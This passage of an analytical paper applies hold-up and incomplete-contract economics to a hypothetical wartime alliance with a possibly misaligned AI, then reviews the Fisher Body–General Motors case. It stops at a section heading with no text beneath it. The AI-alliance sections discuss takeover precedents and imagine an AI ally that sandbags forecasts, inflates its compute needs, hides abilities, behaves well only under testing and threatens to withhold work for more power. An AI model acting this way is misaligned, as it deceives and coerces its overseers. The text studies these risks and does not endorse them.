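# Hold-up and Residual Control over AI Assets after a Wartime Alliance

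## The wartime bargain between a faction and an AI

A wartime alliance between humans and an artificial intelligence is, so far, a thought experiment. A state, coalition or political group (the faction) gives an AI system computing power, data and access to its networks, and the system helps the faction defeat a human rival. The two sides adapt to each other during the war, and much of what each invests would be worth little outside the alliance. After the faction wins, the partners still have the machines, the records and the AI itself, but they no longer share an enemy.

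In economics, hold-up occurs when a firm has sunk money into dealing with one partner and the partner uses that investment to force better terms. Much of the remedy depends on who holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract left open. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Hart's Nobel lecture, traces the theory to the question of why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. No published model seems to cover an AI ally at the end of a war. Extending the theory to one requires assuming that an AI system can be a party to a bargain, which the economists never had to do.

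### Why enlist a system one does not trust

Suppose that two evenly matched factions have fought to a standstill, and that one of them has access to an AI system that can plan supply routes, sift intelligence and coordinate units faster than its own staff can. The faction suspects that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intend. A system can be misaligned without malice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game. Because OpenAI rewarded points, the system learned to spin in circles around the targets that earned them and never finished the race. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also covers graver cases, since it includes any propensity of an AI to use its capabilities against human intentions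 or values.

A faction might accept the risk of betrayal if an AI ally raises its chance of winning enough. Suppose the faction values defeat at 0 and victory with its control intact at 1. It wins with probability p alone and with a higher probability p′ alongside the AI, but after a joint victory there is a probability q that the AI turns on it and takes everything, an outcome also valued at 0. The alliance is then worthwhile if p′(1 − q) > p. A faction whose chance of winning would rise from 50% to 80% gains from the alliance as long as q is below 37.5%, while one whose chance would rise from 90% to 95% should refuse if q is above about 5%. If betrayal is instead valued at −1, the limit in the first case falls to just under 19%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the faction can estimate q, which is hard to do with a system that may hide its aims.

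Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, give reasons to expect such choices in civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a clash between great powers. Delay is more dangerous during a war, and alignment work takes time and money, so leaders who fear defeat more than they fear the system may deploy it early in command, logistics and intelligence. If a long war has weakened the state's institutions, they may also let it make decisions that people used to make. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper. They also note that a failure at the front can be devastating, so commanders may prefer a slower system that they can predict. The choice then depends largely on how much worse the safer system performs. If the gap is very small, the faction has no reason to use the untrusted one, so the scenario requires that the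 safer alternative be clearly weaker or not exist.

The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is a loose precedent. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes how the people of Tlaxcala joined a small Spanish force against the Aztecs. At the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region, including their allies. Kokotajlo imagines a modern version in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them and the advisers end up as the real rulers. He says he is not a historian, and we cannot tell from three successful conquests how often such alliances end this way.

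The AI must also have reason to accept the bargain. *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses misaligned systems that act strategically and sabotage their developers' safety work. An early system of this kind has little chance of seizing power alone and should expect a more capable successor to replace it, so a modest but credible payment may be better than its alternatives. In the essay's scenario, a company buys honesty and useful work in peacetime. The same reasoning applies to a faction buying an AI's help to win a war, provided that the AI is weak when the deal begins.

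Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* raises the concern that an AI also has little reason to believe humans' promises, because they control so much of its situation. The two sides may not have enough to trade, either. The forum post *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* puts the chance of a large and clearly recognisable range of terms acceptable to both below 80%. A military stalemate probably widens that range, because victory is worth so much to the faction and a data centre costs it comparatively little.

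### Weights, compute and data

Unlike the Spaniards in Mexico, who carried their own weapons, an AI ally runs on three assets that someone else can own.

A trained model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers produce them by training the model on examples rather than writing out rules for its behaviour. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model. A copy works as well as the original. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access over a network. Others publish them, so users can inspect and modify the model. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* presents this as useful for fitting models to particular defence tasks.

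Compute means the chips, data centres and electric power that a model needs. Training a large model takes a great deal of compute over a limited period, while running it takes a continuing supply that grows with the number of copies in use. Unlike weights, compute is physical. A chip busy with one job cannot do another, and a data centre has a fixed location, so an army can surround it or cut its power.

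Developers train a model on a huge body of text and other data, and the weights already hold the result. In a war, the model also needs current data, such as maps, stock levels, intercepted messages and reports from the front. Engineers can use the record of its wartime work to train it further, so that some of what it learned about the faction passes into the weights.

Model weights cannot be used without compute. A faction with a data centre but no weights would have to train a replacement model from scratch, which would take time it may not have during a war. A faction with both weights and compute but no current data would have a capable general model that lacks information such as where the fuel is.

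### The parties

Besides the human rival, the case has four parties. The faction fights the war. The AI ally is the system itself, treated as a party with its own aims. The developer trained the model and in ordinary times holds its weights, and the cloud operator owns the data centres where it runs. One company can be both. According to TechSpot, Microsoft and Amazon build models and also supply the computing environments in which models run.

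The developer and the cloud operator matter as long as they can refuse to cooperate. Once the faction has bought or nationalised them, or has taken the weights and data centres by force, the bargain is between the faction and the AI alone. If a government only rents access, any dispute over terms may be with the company rather than the model.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give part of the case for treating software as a bargaining party. When the goal that training instilled in an AI differs from what people value, the AI and the people each pursue their own goals, even at the other's expense. The AI may then need incentives even though designers choose its goals, much like a human employee, whom economists assume to have goals of his own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see this problem in ordinary systems, but the wartime scenario also requires an ally that can negotiate, remember what it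 agreed to and act on it later. The scenario assumes one ally with one set of aims, although a model runs as many copies at once. Redwood Research considers it an unsettled problem how a deal struck with an AI in one context would hold in others.

### From agreement to renegotiation

The alliance passes through four stages. At the agreement, the faction promises compute, data and access, and its AI ally promises help. They may also include a few terms for the peace, such as how much compute the ally will keep. Investment follows and lasts as long as the fighting. Victory then removes the rival. In the renegotiation, the faction and the ally settle who gets what, perhaps in formal talks, or perhaps because one of them starts to act as if the old terms had lapsed.

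The faction's largest wartime investment is reorganising its command and logistics around one model. Officers learn to query it, programmers connect it to depots and radar stations, and the former planners move to other posts. The faction drops other AI suppliers because it has no time to run two systems side by side. Switching models would require it to redo most of this work.

The ally learns the faction's systems, including how the supply codes work, which sensors fail in the cold, and which commanders overstate their losses. Little of this knowledge would help it work with another partner. It also shows the faction what it can do, which it cannot undo. Redwood Research observes that an AI has reason to disclose nothing until it is confident that humans will not use the information to worsen its bargaining position. The ally also gives up the rival's offer, which no longer exists once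 the rival has lost. Whether an AI bears costs in the economist's sense is open to dispute, since it spends no money of its own. But it cannot use the computing time it spends on the faction's railways for its own aims, and refusing an offer is a loss on almost any view of what the ally wants.

There are no reports of a state striking a bargain with an AI system as a party in its own right, but the faction's half of the investment has a real counterpart in the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's model Claude. Valinsky (2026), in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, reported for CNN that Claude was the only model available on the Pentagon's classified network until the spring of 2026. According to the BBC reporting in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the military had embedded Claude in Maven, its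 main platform for intelligence data, and used it in operations against Iran. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon gave itself six months from 27 February to remove the model. It announced that it had finished on 5 October, more than a month late. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, took the delay as a sign that such systems are "not just plug and play".

Accounts differ on how much the switch hurt the Pentagon. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the switch had no operational impact, though his company has an interest in looking able to swap models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions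 of ChatGPT, but also called relying on a single model a mistake. Part of the delay in changing suppliers is procedural. New entrants quoted in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* said the military now admits them to its secret networks in under three months, down from 18 or more. The Pentagon therefore depended on Claude for months. The faction in the scenario depends more heavily on its AI and has no second supplier ready.

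Evidence for the ally's independence is thinner. Kempkey and colleagues cite two loss-of-control incidents from the summer of 2026, one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI evaluation. The incidents are evidence that a system can act outside the limits people set for it, but not that it can make and keep a bargain, which nobody has tested in anything like a war.

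### What the agreement leaves out

An incomplete contract is an agreement that doesn't cover some future situations or can't be enforced in them. Nearly all contracts are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, due next Tuesday at a fixed price. The order doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, even though it looks complete.

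A wartime agreement with an AI has far larger gaps. Suppose it obliges the ally to support the defence of the faction's territory, and two years after victory a crowd occupies a provincial governor's office. The agreement may not settle whether "defence" covers that, or reading the mail of former enemies, advising on an election, training a successor model, or lending the ally to a friendly state. The drafters could have settled any one of these questions but not all of them, for reasons that appear in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's survey of why contracts are incomplete. The drafters will not foresee some uses, and covering others would take hours of drafting that a general staff under attack does not have. Outsiders could not verify some promises, such as the ally's promise always to give its best advice or the faction's promise to destroy copies of the weights.

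Gaps in the bargain can also be deliberate. The partners may expect to know more after the war and plan to negotiate then. Or each may keep quiet to avoid revealing its thinking. An AI that asks what will happen to it after victory shows that it has been considering the matter, and a faction that insists on a shutdown clause reveals that it may shut the AI down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubted that these strategic motives carry over readily to AI, because designers do not bargain with machines over the machines' goals. In a wartime alliance the two sides do bargain, so the motives apply.

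If the faction tried to avoid the need for a contract by training its AI ally to want what the faction wants, it would face the same problem of incompleteness. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training, is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract: designers cannot foresee every circumstance, and they cannot always express what they value in a form that a system can learn.

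When the agreement runs out, someone still has to decide on any uses of the AI ally that it didn't specify. For firms, Hart answers that the owner of the asset decides, and that this right is what ownership means. A coal mine is separate from its manager, so a buyer can take over the mine and replace the manager. This answer is harder to apply to an AI's weights, because a faction that claims the right to decide what happens to them is claiming the right to copy, alter or delete the party it bargained with.

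## Relationship-specific investment and hold-up

Gaps in an agreement do little harm when the partners can easily leave each other. A general staff that buys diesel on the open market can change sellers when a dispute arises, and the seller can find another customer. Gaps do more harm when one side has already spent money or effort that pays off only with this partner. Economists call such spending a relationship-specific investment, and the value at risk in it is the quasi-rent.

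### The quasi-rent

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, define an asset's quasi-rent as the excess of its value over its salvage value, which is its value in the next-best use. In their example, a publisher agrees to pay the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day. Running the press costs the owner $1,500 a day, and the purchase price, spread over the machine's life, comes to $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent is therefore 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000, or $3,000 a day. The calculation leaves out the $4,000 because the owner has already spent it.

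The publisher may not be able to take all of the $3,000. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500 a day, the first can push the price down only to just above that figure, which puts about $2,000 at risk. If there is no second publisher, the price can fall to about $2,500 before the owner would rather move the press, so the whole $3,000 is at risk.

The same arithmetic applies to a wartime alliance. Suppose the faction spends 60 units connecting its depots and railways to the AI ally. The connections are worth 100 to the faction while the ally works through them and 20 if it stops, since clerks could still use the cables and screens. The quasi-rent is 80. Before spending anything, the faction stood to gain 40 from the project. Once it has spent the 60, it stands to lose 80 if the ally withdraws, so it would rather concede anything worth less than 80 than lose the ally. The ally could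 demand computing power or authority over some branch of government.

How much the ally gets depends on the bargaining. Klein notes in *Asset specificity and holdups* that theoretical models often assume an equal split. In that case the ally takes 40 and the faction keeps 60, exactly what it spent, so it gains nothing by investing. If the connections had cost 65, the faction would lose 5 on a project that creates 35 for the two sides together. In general, an investor who foresees the split goes ahead only if the outside value plus its share of the quasi-rent exceeds the cost. Here the faction would refuse every project that costs more than 60, although any project costing less than 100 is worth carrying out.

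### Why the agreement does not prevent it

Oliver Williamson, who set out his approach in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) and developed it over the next decade, traced the problem to two assumptions about people. The first, bounded rationality, is that people try to act rationally but can foresee and work out only so much, so complex contracts have gaps. The second is opportunism, which *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) defines as "self-interest seeking with guile". Williamson assumes only that some people behave this way some of the time and that others can rarely identify them in advance.

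Limited foresight and opportunism would each do little damage alone. If the partners could foresee everything, they could write a complete contract that left an opportunist no room. If they had limited foresight but were trustworthy, they could fill all the gaps with one general clause, a promise to "behave responsibly rather than seek individual advantage" whenever the agreement needs adapting (Williamson 1979, *Transaction-Cost Economics*). That clause fails because nobody can enforce it against a partner who lies. Hold-up also requires a change after signing, because without surprises each side could insist on the original terms. In a wartime alliance, victory is a large change whose date the partners cannot specify in the contract.

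Williamson had human beings in mind. He remarked in passing in the 1985 book that robots are obedient without social conditioning, though only within a limited range of responses. A misaligned AI ally has a much wider range, and its obedience is in doubt. It might also foresee more contingencies than its partner's lawyers, but the contract would still be incomplete, because the humans would have to understand the extra clauses before they could safely agree to them.

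Screening also works differently for AI, because copies of one model probably share their dispositions. An employer can test many applicants and learn which ones cheat, while a faction that tests one copy learns something about all of them. But if the model behaves well only when it detects a likely test, the faction will misjudge every copy in the same way.

### Four kinds of specific asset

In 1985 Williamson sorted specific assets into four kinds, and each has a counterpart in the alliance.

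Site specificity arises when partners place successive stages of production side by side to save on transport and inventory, and cannot move them afterwards. The faction might build a data centre beside its one well-defended dam and bury a cable from there to the air-defence headquarters. The ally might then move its long-running work into that building, which has no outside network connection. The ally's weights are easy to copy, so its exposure to hold-up comes almost entirely from this isolation.

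An investment is physically specific when it produces equipment made for one partner, such as the dies that stamp a single car part. A faction makes this kind of investment when it orders drones whose control chips run only the ally's models. The ally makes one when it spends computing time on a small model that reads a make of radar only the faction uses.

Human specificity comes from learning on the job. Williamson's 1979 article retells the philosopher Michael Polanyi's story of a Hungarian factory that imported a machine for blowing light bulbs and failed for a year to make a flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran well in Germany. The Hungarian workers lacked unwritten know-how that the German workers had. Officers who work with the ally for two years would acquire similar know-how, such as which of its estimates tend to run high. The two sides would also develop a shorthand in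 which a couple of words stand for a page of orders, and Williamson counts such private language among the savings that partners lose when they part. The ally's knowledge of the shorthand and of the officers' habits is specific in the same way, although the term "human" fits it awkwardly. Any secrets it learns about the faction are a partial exception, because the rival would pay a great deal for them while the war lasts.

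Dedicated assets are general-purpose capacity that a supplier would not have built without one large customer. Suppose the faction builds six data centres full of standard chips to run the ally. Other models could use the chips, but a ruined peacetime economy might need only one of the six. The ally might use a large share of its computing allowance to prepare copies for convoy planning, and few others will want so many of them after the war. Copies are easy to make, so this is probably the ally's smallest exposure to hold-up.

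Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), lists two further kinds of asset specificity, brand-name capital and temporal specificity. The temporal kind matters most in a war, when a substitute that arrives a week late may be worthless. Klein and colleagues give a commercial parallel. Newspaper publishers generally owned their presses and book publishers generally did not, possibly because a book can wait for another printer. Air defence is more like newspaper publishing in this respect.

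### From many partners to one

When a buyer first invites bids, many suppliers may be able to do the job. The winner then builds special equipment and learns the buyer's ways, so at renewal the losing bidders can no longer compete on equal terms. Williamson's 1985 book calls this change the fundamental transformation. The buyer and supplier began in a market where it hardly mattered who traded with whom, but now each would lose by leaving the other.

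At the start of a war, a faction might try out five AI systems and choose one. Two years later, the other four may be just as capable, but none has spent two years working on the faction's railways. The chosen system has also lost the rival faction as a possible partner.

The transformation requires several available partners at the start, as Williamson's 1979 article assumes. If only one AI system is strong enough to break a stalemate, the faction faces a monopolist from the first day, and a high price at that point is not hold-up. Klein and colleagues distinguish monopoly rents, which come from barriers that keep rival assets out of a market, from quasi-rents, which can arise even with free entry once an installed asset is expensive to move. An AI ally may well collect both, and the faction would have to pay the monopoly rent even if it had invested nothing.

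A close relationship also produces trust, which works against hold-up. Williamson notes that people who deal with each other under a contract for years may refuse to exploit its literal terms. He cites Charles Babbage's account of a German firm that kept ordering from an English manufacturer during Napoleon's blockade of British goods. The firm's letters were signed with a first name or not at all, yet every payment arrived as agreed. Babbage credited the firms' established character, while Williamson suspects that specialised investments on both sides also helped sustain the relationship. It is unclear what would restrain an AI in the same way. The officers who work with it might come to trust it, but their trust would not show that the AI is trustworthy.

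### Hold-up and its neighbours

"Hold-up" originally meant highway robbery. According to Brooks, in *The holdup game*, Americans were also using it for lawful extortion by the early twentieth century, and a 1976 article by Victor Goldberg brought it into modern economics. Economists now use it both for extracting concessions from a partner and for the underinvestment that results when this is expected. Brooks finds the theoretical idea well defined but actual cases hard to identify, which is one reason to distinguish hold-up from four things that resemble it.

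A partner can hold the other up without breaking any term of their contract. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, imagines someone who builds a house on land held under a long lease. The landowner cannot raise the rent, but can close the road for claimed repairs or interfere with the water supply if the lease covers neither. A threat to break a clear term is harder to classify. The owner of the printing press might threaten to take it away even though a court would forbid this, because a few days without a press would cost a newspaper dearly. Similarly, an ally that had promised to run the grain trains and threatened to stop during the harvest unless it got another data centre would be threatening a breach to carry out a hold-up.

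Hold-up does not require deception either. Williamson's definition of opportunism includes guile, which Klein calls misleading. In Klein's view, hold-up requires only that conditions change in a way the contract does not cover, and that the party holding up its partner gains more than it loses in reputation. An ally could openly say that it will stop guiding the trains next month unless it gets more chips. Hold-up is harder to identify when nobody can check the ally's claim. Suppose the ally reports that air defence now needs twice the computing power. Its request would look the same whether the need was real or the ally wanted the chips for itself, in which case it would be both deceiving the faction and holding it up.

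A shirker does less than promised where the partner cannot easily see it and hopes to go unnoticed, whereas someone attempting a hold-up must let the partner know what they want in order to win a concession. The two are harder to tell apart when slow work serves as a signal. For example, an ally's customs forecasts might get worse in the month before talks on its computing allowance and improve the day after it gets an increase. This would be shirking if the ally were merely saving effort for its own projects, but the timing suggests a demand, even though the ally never stated one.

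In ordinary lock-in, a customer would find it expensive to change suppliers. This makes hold-up possible, but many suppliers never exploit it. Others do so on terms the customer understood from the start, as when a firm sells a machine cheaply and charges more for the refills. Similarly, if the ally works almost free in the first year and both sides know that it will want a larger share later, the later bill is a delayed price rather than a hold-up. The 1978 paper treated hold-ups as surprises to short-sighted or ignorant partners. Klein dropped that assumption in 1988 and now treats hold-up as a risk that partners knowingly run. On that view, if the faction thought a larger demand was possible but unlikely, the demand is a hold-up even though nobody fooled the faction.

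### Efficient bargaining and lost investment

One objection is that hold-up only moves money around. The faction and the ally both want the trains to run, so they will agree on a price that keeps them running. The economist Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach an efficient result however the law assigns the rights between them. Klein accepts much of this. When two parties have similar information and clear rights, he expects them to settle with little waste, and he reads one episode in the General Motors dispute that way. Williamson accepts less of it. He argues in his Nobel lecture that no actual contract can be renegotiated without cost, and he reads the rest of Coase's paper as making the same point.

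Even perfect bargaining comes too late to undo the loss from underinvestment. Suppose that linking a depot to the ally costs 6. The first link is worth 20, later ones are worth 16, 13, 10, 7 and 4, and none has any value outside the alliance. Five links give the two sides their largest joint gain, 36 after costs. A faction that pays for the links but expects to keep only half their value stops after three, because its half of the fourth link's value is 5, less than the cost of 6. The joint gain is then 31. Later talks can divide the 31 but cannot recover the missing 5, because the faction never built the other two links. Who owns the assets also affects the split, and so the incentive to invest.

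Coase thought that concern for future business usually prevents hold-ups, since these are seldom observed. Klein replied in 1988 that nobody observes the investments cautious partners decline to make. Partners who do invest may also spend on protection. Klein and colleagues mention larger stocks and standby equipment that would not otherwise be worth having. A faction might keep human planners idle in case its ally withdraws, and the ally might hide abilities it would otherwise use.

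The reply is weaker in a war than in business. Suppose the faction expects to lose the war without the ally's help and values defeat at −200. It would then make the earlier investment of 60 even if it expected the ally to take the entire quasi-rent of 80, because ending up at 20 − 60 = −40 is much better than defeat. Fear of hold-up will therefore do little to reduce investments that decide the war. It should do more to reduce those that matter mainly afterwards, such as linking the tax office to the ally or letting the ally prepare the plan for demobilisation.

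The objection that only the division changes is therefore largely right for the war-winning investments. But the division can do more harm here than between two companies, whose shareholders can divide a sum of money without changing its size. The ally's share may consist of computing power or control of a ministry, which it can use in the next round of bargaining. Klein's condition that both sides have similar information may also fail, since the ally could know far more about its own abilities than the faction does.

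### Replaceable models

The other objection is that modern AI models are general-purpose. The same system writes letters, plans routes and reads satellite images, and competing firms sell others that do much the same. Williamson argued in 1979 that buyers of standard goods face little danger because they can easily turn to another source. If the faction can swap one model for another, the ally has little power to hold it up.

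The objection is correct that the model is not specific to the relationship, but it omits what the faction has built around the model. Staff training, connections to old databases, security approvals and the private shorthand are all specific. Williamson points out in the Nobel lecture that some specificity develops only as the partners carry out the contract. A general-purpose system can therefore become hard to replace even if the system itself does not change.

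The Pentagon's late removal of Claude is the best recent evidence, and it is mixed. The Pentagon could not change models quickly, despite having enormous resources and several willing suppliers. But it did change, and if its technology chief was right that users preferred the replacement, the loss in value was small or even negative for some tasks. He had reason to play down the difficulty, however. Part of the delay came from admission to secret networks, a form of specificity that the government created and could reduce by changing its rules. One department's experience is not enough to estimate switching costs in general.

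A substitute model reduces the quasi-rent, as the second publisher did for the printing press. In the earlier example, the faction's connections cost 60 and are worth 100. If the faction could move to another model at a cost of 10 and keep 70 of the value, its next-best use would be worth 60 instead of 20, and the quasi-rent would fall from 80 to 40. With an equal split, the faction would pay 20 and keep 80, a gain of 20 after the cost of investing. The option to switch protects the faction even if it never uses it.

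The faction could try to secure this position in advance by designing its systems to work with any model. Williamson treats specificity as partly a design choice and says that reducing it usually worsens performance. That is often a good trade in peacetime, but a faction near defeat has less reason to accept slower air defence in return for a stronger position after the war.

The premise of the alliance also limits the objection, because it rules out a safe model of equal strength. Any good substitute is therefore probably another system the faction distrusts. The faction might still use one to bargain with the other, provided that the second has access to the networks, enough computing power, and aims that do not lead it to side with the first. Replaceability therefore reduces hold-up most for a government at peace with several suppliers, and least for a faction whose one exceptionally capable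 ally has worked inside its command system throughout the war.

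## Fisher Body and General Motors

The best-known example of hold-up in economics is the relationship between General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made bodies for GM's cars. GM depended on Fisher Body alone for a part it could not make itself, signed a ten-year contract with it in 1919 and took it over completely in 1926. Klein, Crawford and Alchian used the case in their 1978 paper, and many textbooks and articles repeated it. The April 2000 issue of the *Journal of Law and Economics* included four papers on the case, which reached conflicting conclusions about whether a hold-up had ever happened. It helps to separate what the documents establish from what economists have inferred before using the case to predict how an AI ally might behave.

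### The agreement of 1919

In 1919 closed cars were expensive and made up about a tenth of the industry's output, and GM had neither the plants nor the knowledge to build bodies for them. Fisher Body, run by six brothers, had both, and it also supplied Ford, Hudson and other car makers. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, describes how GM tried at least twice to hire four of the brothers, who refused to split up. Ford then gave Fisher its largest order yet for closed bodies, and financiers in Cleveland offered the brothers a new $10 million company to manage.

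GM outbid the Cleveland group. Under the September 1919 agreement, described in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000), GM bought 300,000 new shares at $92 each, $27.6 million in all, which gave it 60% of Fisher Body. But it accepted much less power than a 60% owner would normally have. For five years its shares were held in a voting trust whose four trustees, two from each side, could act only unanimously. Each side named half of the 14 directors, and the Fisher side named five of the seven members of the committee that ran operations. The brothers agreed to stay for five years in return for salaries and 5% of the profits. They wanted to be free to leave after that, and one of them later accepted a lawyer's description of the arrangement as a "trial marriage".

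The supply contract was to last until 1929. GM promised Fisher as much of its closed-body business as Fisher could handle, at cost plus 17.6%. Fisher could not charge GM more than it charged other customers for similar bodies. Klein explained in 1988 that Fisher needed a promise that GM would not threaten to leave, because it had to invest in plants that would be worth much less without GM's orders. GM in turn needed a price formula, because its promise left it unable to buy elsewhere.

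The formula also rewarded waste. According to *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (Klein 2000), "cost" meant variable cost, such as wages and transport, and the 17.6% was presumably there to cover plant and overheads. If a machine that cost Fisher $100 a year saved $150 a year in wages, the two companies together would gain $50. But the price to GM would fall by $176.40, which is the saved wages plus the surcharge on them. Fisher's costs would fall by only $50, leaving it $126.40 worse off. Fisher would also earn 17.6 cents on every dollar it spent moving bodies from a distant plant.

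### Growth and the purchase of 1926

Closed cars rose from 17% of the industry's sales in 1920 to 24% in 1923 and 72% in 1926. GM's output grew by half between 1919 and 1924 and more than doubled in the next two years. Klein estimates that Fisher's sales of closed bodies to GM rose by about 200% in those two years.

GM wanted a body plant next to each of its assembly plants, and in 1922 its executives discussed who would pay for them with Fred Fisher, the eldest brother. A memorandum that Coase found records that Fisher suggested the companies build the plants on GM's land and lease them to Fisher Body. Those at the meeting agreed that GM should own the plants. In a later short paper, Klein describes the 1922 change as GM making half of the additional investment required of Fisher, with the price formula unchanged.

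The voting trust and the brothers' employment contracts expired in October 1924. GM kept the brothers by giving them a stake in its bonus plan in place of their share of Fisher's profits, and three of them now sat on GM's board. The following year, Fisher could not make bodies fast enough, so GM's Chevrolet division had to cut its production schedule. GM also wanted Fisher to build a plant beside the Buick works in Flint, Michigan, but Fisher preferred to keep shipping Buick bodies from its main factory in Detroit, 57 miles away.

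In 1926 GM bought the 40% of Fisher Body it did not already own. It paid in its own stock, worth $136 million by Freeland's figures, for shares the market valued at $92 million. A body plant opened in Flint that November, and GM closed the Detroit factory in 1927.

### Did Fisher hold up GM?

Klein and his 1978 co-authors thought it had. In Klein's fuller 1988 account, Fisher exploited the formula by using too much labour and by refusing to put its plants next to GM's. Klein's main source was the testimony that Alfred Sloan, GM's president at the time of the purchase, gave in an antitrust case in the early 1950s. Sloan said that the cost-plus contract had become "burdensome" and that Fisher had been unwilling to invest in the plants GM needed.

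Coase found that Fisher built body plants in eight places between 1922 and 1925, including Pontiac, St Louis, Lansing and Buffalo, and that every one was near a GM plant. Klein replied with a longer list, but it supports the same conclusion, since 12 of the 14 plants Fisher built or bought between 1919 and 1924 were near GM's. Coase thought Sloan's complaint was about which company should put up the money. He found no evidence of wasteful methods and thought them implausible because Fisher would have lost orders from other car makers. He also doubted that GM would have promoted the Fisher brothers while they were exploiting it. The promotions are weaker evidence than they seem, because most came before the Flint dispute.

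Freeland agrees that Fisher did not hold GM up before the merger, but he gives a different reason for the purchase, which is that GM wanted to keep the Fisher brothers. Its executives would buy the company only if the brothers stayed, and Sloan vetoed a plan to push down Fisher's share price because he feared it would drive them away. GM also had other motives, because its engineers needed to design bodies and chassis together once it began changing its models every year, and because Fisher was spending heavily on a plant for Chrysler while Chevrolet was short of bodies. Freeland thinks Fisher had ordinary reasons to refuse to move to Flint, since its largest factory and some important customers were in Detroit.

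Klein (2000) identified the hold-up as Fisher's refusal to build a plant in Flint. He accepted that Fisher had reason to be wary, because the contract had about four years left and a large new plant in Flint would have left Fisher exposed to GM when the contract ended. But he argued that Fisher could have asked for a longer contract, and instead kept shipping bodies from Detroit and charging cost plus 17.6%, knowing that GM could not buy elsewhere.

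This argument holds only if the price formula was still in force in 1925. Freeland cites two business historians, Alfred Chandler and Stephen Salsbury, who wrote that GM and Fisher replaced it in 1924. Klein checked the documents they cited and found that these concerned only the Fisher brothers' employment. He also quotes a May 1926 letter in which Fisher's directors told shareholders that the 1919 contract had a short time left to run. Freeland points out that the letter does not mention the formula, but Klein's evidence is stronger.

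The hold-up account also requires that GM could not order Fisher to build in Flint. Freeland argues that GM could have done so by voting its 60% after the trust expired. Klein answers that GM still named only half of the board, and he cites Sloan's testimony that GM had to respect the minority shareholders. They also disagree about the brothers' motives. Freeland thinks that the new bonus plan tied their pay to GM's success. Klein calculates that the plan gave them less than 2% of GM, while they owned about 20% of Fisher Body, so they still gained by moving money from GM to Fisher. GM's stake reduced the harm, however, because 60 cents of every extra dollar of profit that Fisher made from GM belonged to GM as a shareholder.

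The issue's fourth paper, *The Fable of Fisher Body* by Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber, explains the merger mainly by the need for closer coordination. Klein agrees that coordination mattered but says the paper overlooks the Flint dispute and does not explain why a merger coordinated production better than a contract could. He argues that a long-term contract is rigid, whereas GM, as the owner, could tell Fisher's managers what to do as conditions changed.

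### The hold-up moves to 1922

In 2000 Klein wrote that the contract had worked well until 1924 and broken down in 1925. In a later paper he dated the hold-up to 1922. On this later account, Fisher held GM up by resisting its request for plants beside GM's own, and did not need to build any in the wrong place. GM got the plants by paying half of the new investment under an unchanged formula.

Invented figures illustrate Fisher's gain. Suppose Fisher spends $100 million a year on wages and other variable costs and has $100 million invested in plant. The surcharge brings in $17.6 million, or 17.6% of Fisher's investment, and Fisher must also pay its overheads from this amount. GM's orders then double, and production needs twice as much plant. If Fisher pays for all of it, the surcharge is $35.2 million on $200 million, which is still 17.6%. If GM pays for half of the new plant, Fisher has $150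 million invested, and its return rises to about 23.5%.

Coase's evidence about plant locations does not refute this version, and GM did put money into several of the plants. But when Coase toured American factories in 1931 and 1932, businessmen told him that a customer normally paid for equipment dedicated to its own orders. If GM was following that custom, its spending does not prove extortion. None of the 1919 terms that Coase lists specifies who would pay for new plants. The size of Fisher's gain is also uncertain. The 1922 memorandum describes Fisher as leasing the plants from GM, and in 2000 Klein described GM's help as financing that Fisher had to repay. Rent or repayments would have reduced Fisher's gain, perhaps to nothing.

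Klein also changed his account of the 1926 purchase. In 1988 and 2000 he treated the generous price as the way Fisher collected its gains. In the later paper, he says that GM refused to pay for the extra profits Fisher had been making since 1922, and that the Flint plant was delayed because the two sides were still bargaining over the purchase. He now thinks GM won that argument.

### The brothers' demand of 1934

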